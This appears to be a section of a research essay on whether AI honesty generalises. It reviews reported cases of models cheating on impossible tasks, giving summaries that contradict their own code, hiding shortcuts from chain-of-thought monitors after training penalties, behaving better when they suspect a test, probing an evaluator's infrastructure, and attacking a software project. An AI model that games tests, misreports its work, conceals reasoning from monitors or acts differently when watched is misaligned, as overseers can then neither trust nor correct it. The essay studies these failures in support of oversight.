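Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per figure. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts. The instruction had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7, which suggests that the model could usually tell cheating from solving the task. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for most of its cheating.

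Cheating on impossible tasks could also come from training that rewarded the model for passing tests, rather than from a failure of transfer. Only a trick can pass the tests for an impossible task, so the model has a reason to cheat, whatever it learned about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues note that misleading behavior seems to get worse on harder tasks. The same incentive could produce that trend, because honest attempts succeed less often as tasks get harder.

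Newer models seem to cheat less, although the results come from different tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. False reports about finished work have also become rarer. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

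The tests behind these improvements count only false reports that an evaluator can expose. They show that developers can reduce dishonesty they can detect, but not whether dishonesty also falls elsewhere. Other results for Mythos 5.1 are a reason not to treat honesty as a single trait. The model made fewer false claims of completion but was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a developer instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it more often complied if it judged the claim to be fairly harmless. One possible cause is that its training put more weight on following instructions.

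One case in the runs peralice examined is closer to the problem of uncheckable answers. A grading model had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed them and at first thought the grader was wrong, because Fable's explanations looked fine. On a closer read, peralice found that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the code, and that the differences changed what the solution did. Fable had written the code itself, so it had access to the correct numbers. This looks like the kind of false answer that a hurried overseer would reward, but it could also be a careless error. peralice calls the investigation tentative.

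The low rates also depend on how well the graders detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its automated cheating detector on examples that people had already identified, but still treats its counts as lower limits. In one case, a setup mistake made a cybersecurity task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. This was easy to detect because it set off a security alert, which a false sentence in a summary would not do.

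### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of dishonesty. An experiment at Google shows how training can make those signs misleading. In a small training run, separate from any released model, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

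During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, it would take 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

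In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It also means the result isn't a clear failure of honesty to transfer. The training directly penalized the model for admitting a shortcut, much as a judge who rejects true confessions would, instead of rewarding admissions and then leaving the model to generalize. The finding matters here mainly because an overseer trying to diagnose a failure may rely on the written reasoning.

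That reasoning may become less useful even without such a penalty. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published by AISI in December 2026, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's news article about the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything could also detect a fault in a program without mentioning it in its reasoning.

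### Models that consider whether someone is testing them

The same findings raise a problem for every test of transfer, because a model may notice that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the weakening of monitoring as a problem for overseers who need to know what deployed agents are doing.

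If a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, only about 12 runs out of 300 would show no sign of that suspicion. Even if none of those 12 failed, the failure rate without suspicion could still be as high as 22%. The model may also have recognized the test in some of the 12 without writing so. The 96% is not a rate of dishonesty, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result.

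Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. An automated investigator examined their internal activity during behavioral tests, and a judge model scored how far this awareness had influenced a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for clear influence in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

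In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the model cheated in only 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

A model that behaves well in tests and worse in use would produce this pattern. But the agent may also infer from the added sentence that someone cares how it behaves, and treat the sentence as an instruction not to cheat. Opus 4.7 responded strongly to such an instruction, and following an instruction isn't concealment. A better experiment would add a third version of the prompt, in which a user in an ordinary setting mentions that the agent's conduct matters. If cheating fell to 7% there too, we could explain the drop without assuming that the model recognized a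 test.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test by AISI. Newer models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation, but the reason is similarly unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

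Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. So a model could answer a direct question truthfully and still reason less accurately while carrying out a task. This bears on transfer more directly than the cheating rates do, because the same model gave conflicting accounts of the same facts. However, the direct question may have prompted the model to consider the harm, in which case it might not have represented the targets as real while it was attacking.

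Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Good behavior in such a situation is weaker evidence, because an honest model and one that is honest only in tests would both behave well. To tell them apart, an overseer can audit answers from real use, or rerun real cases that the model handled badly, with and without signs of a test.
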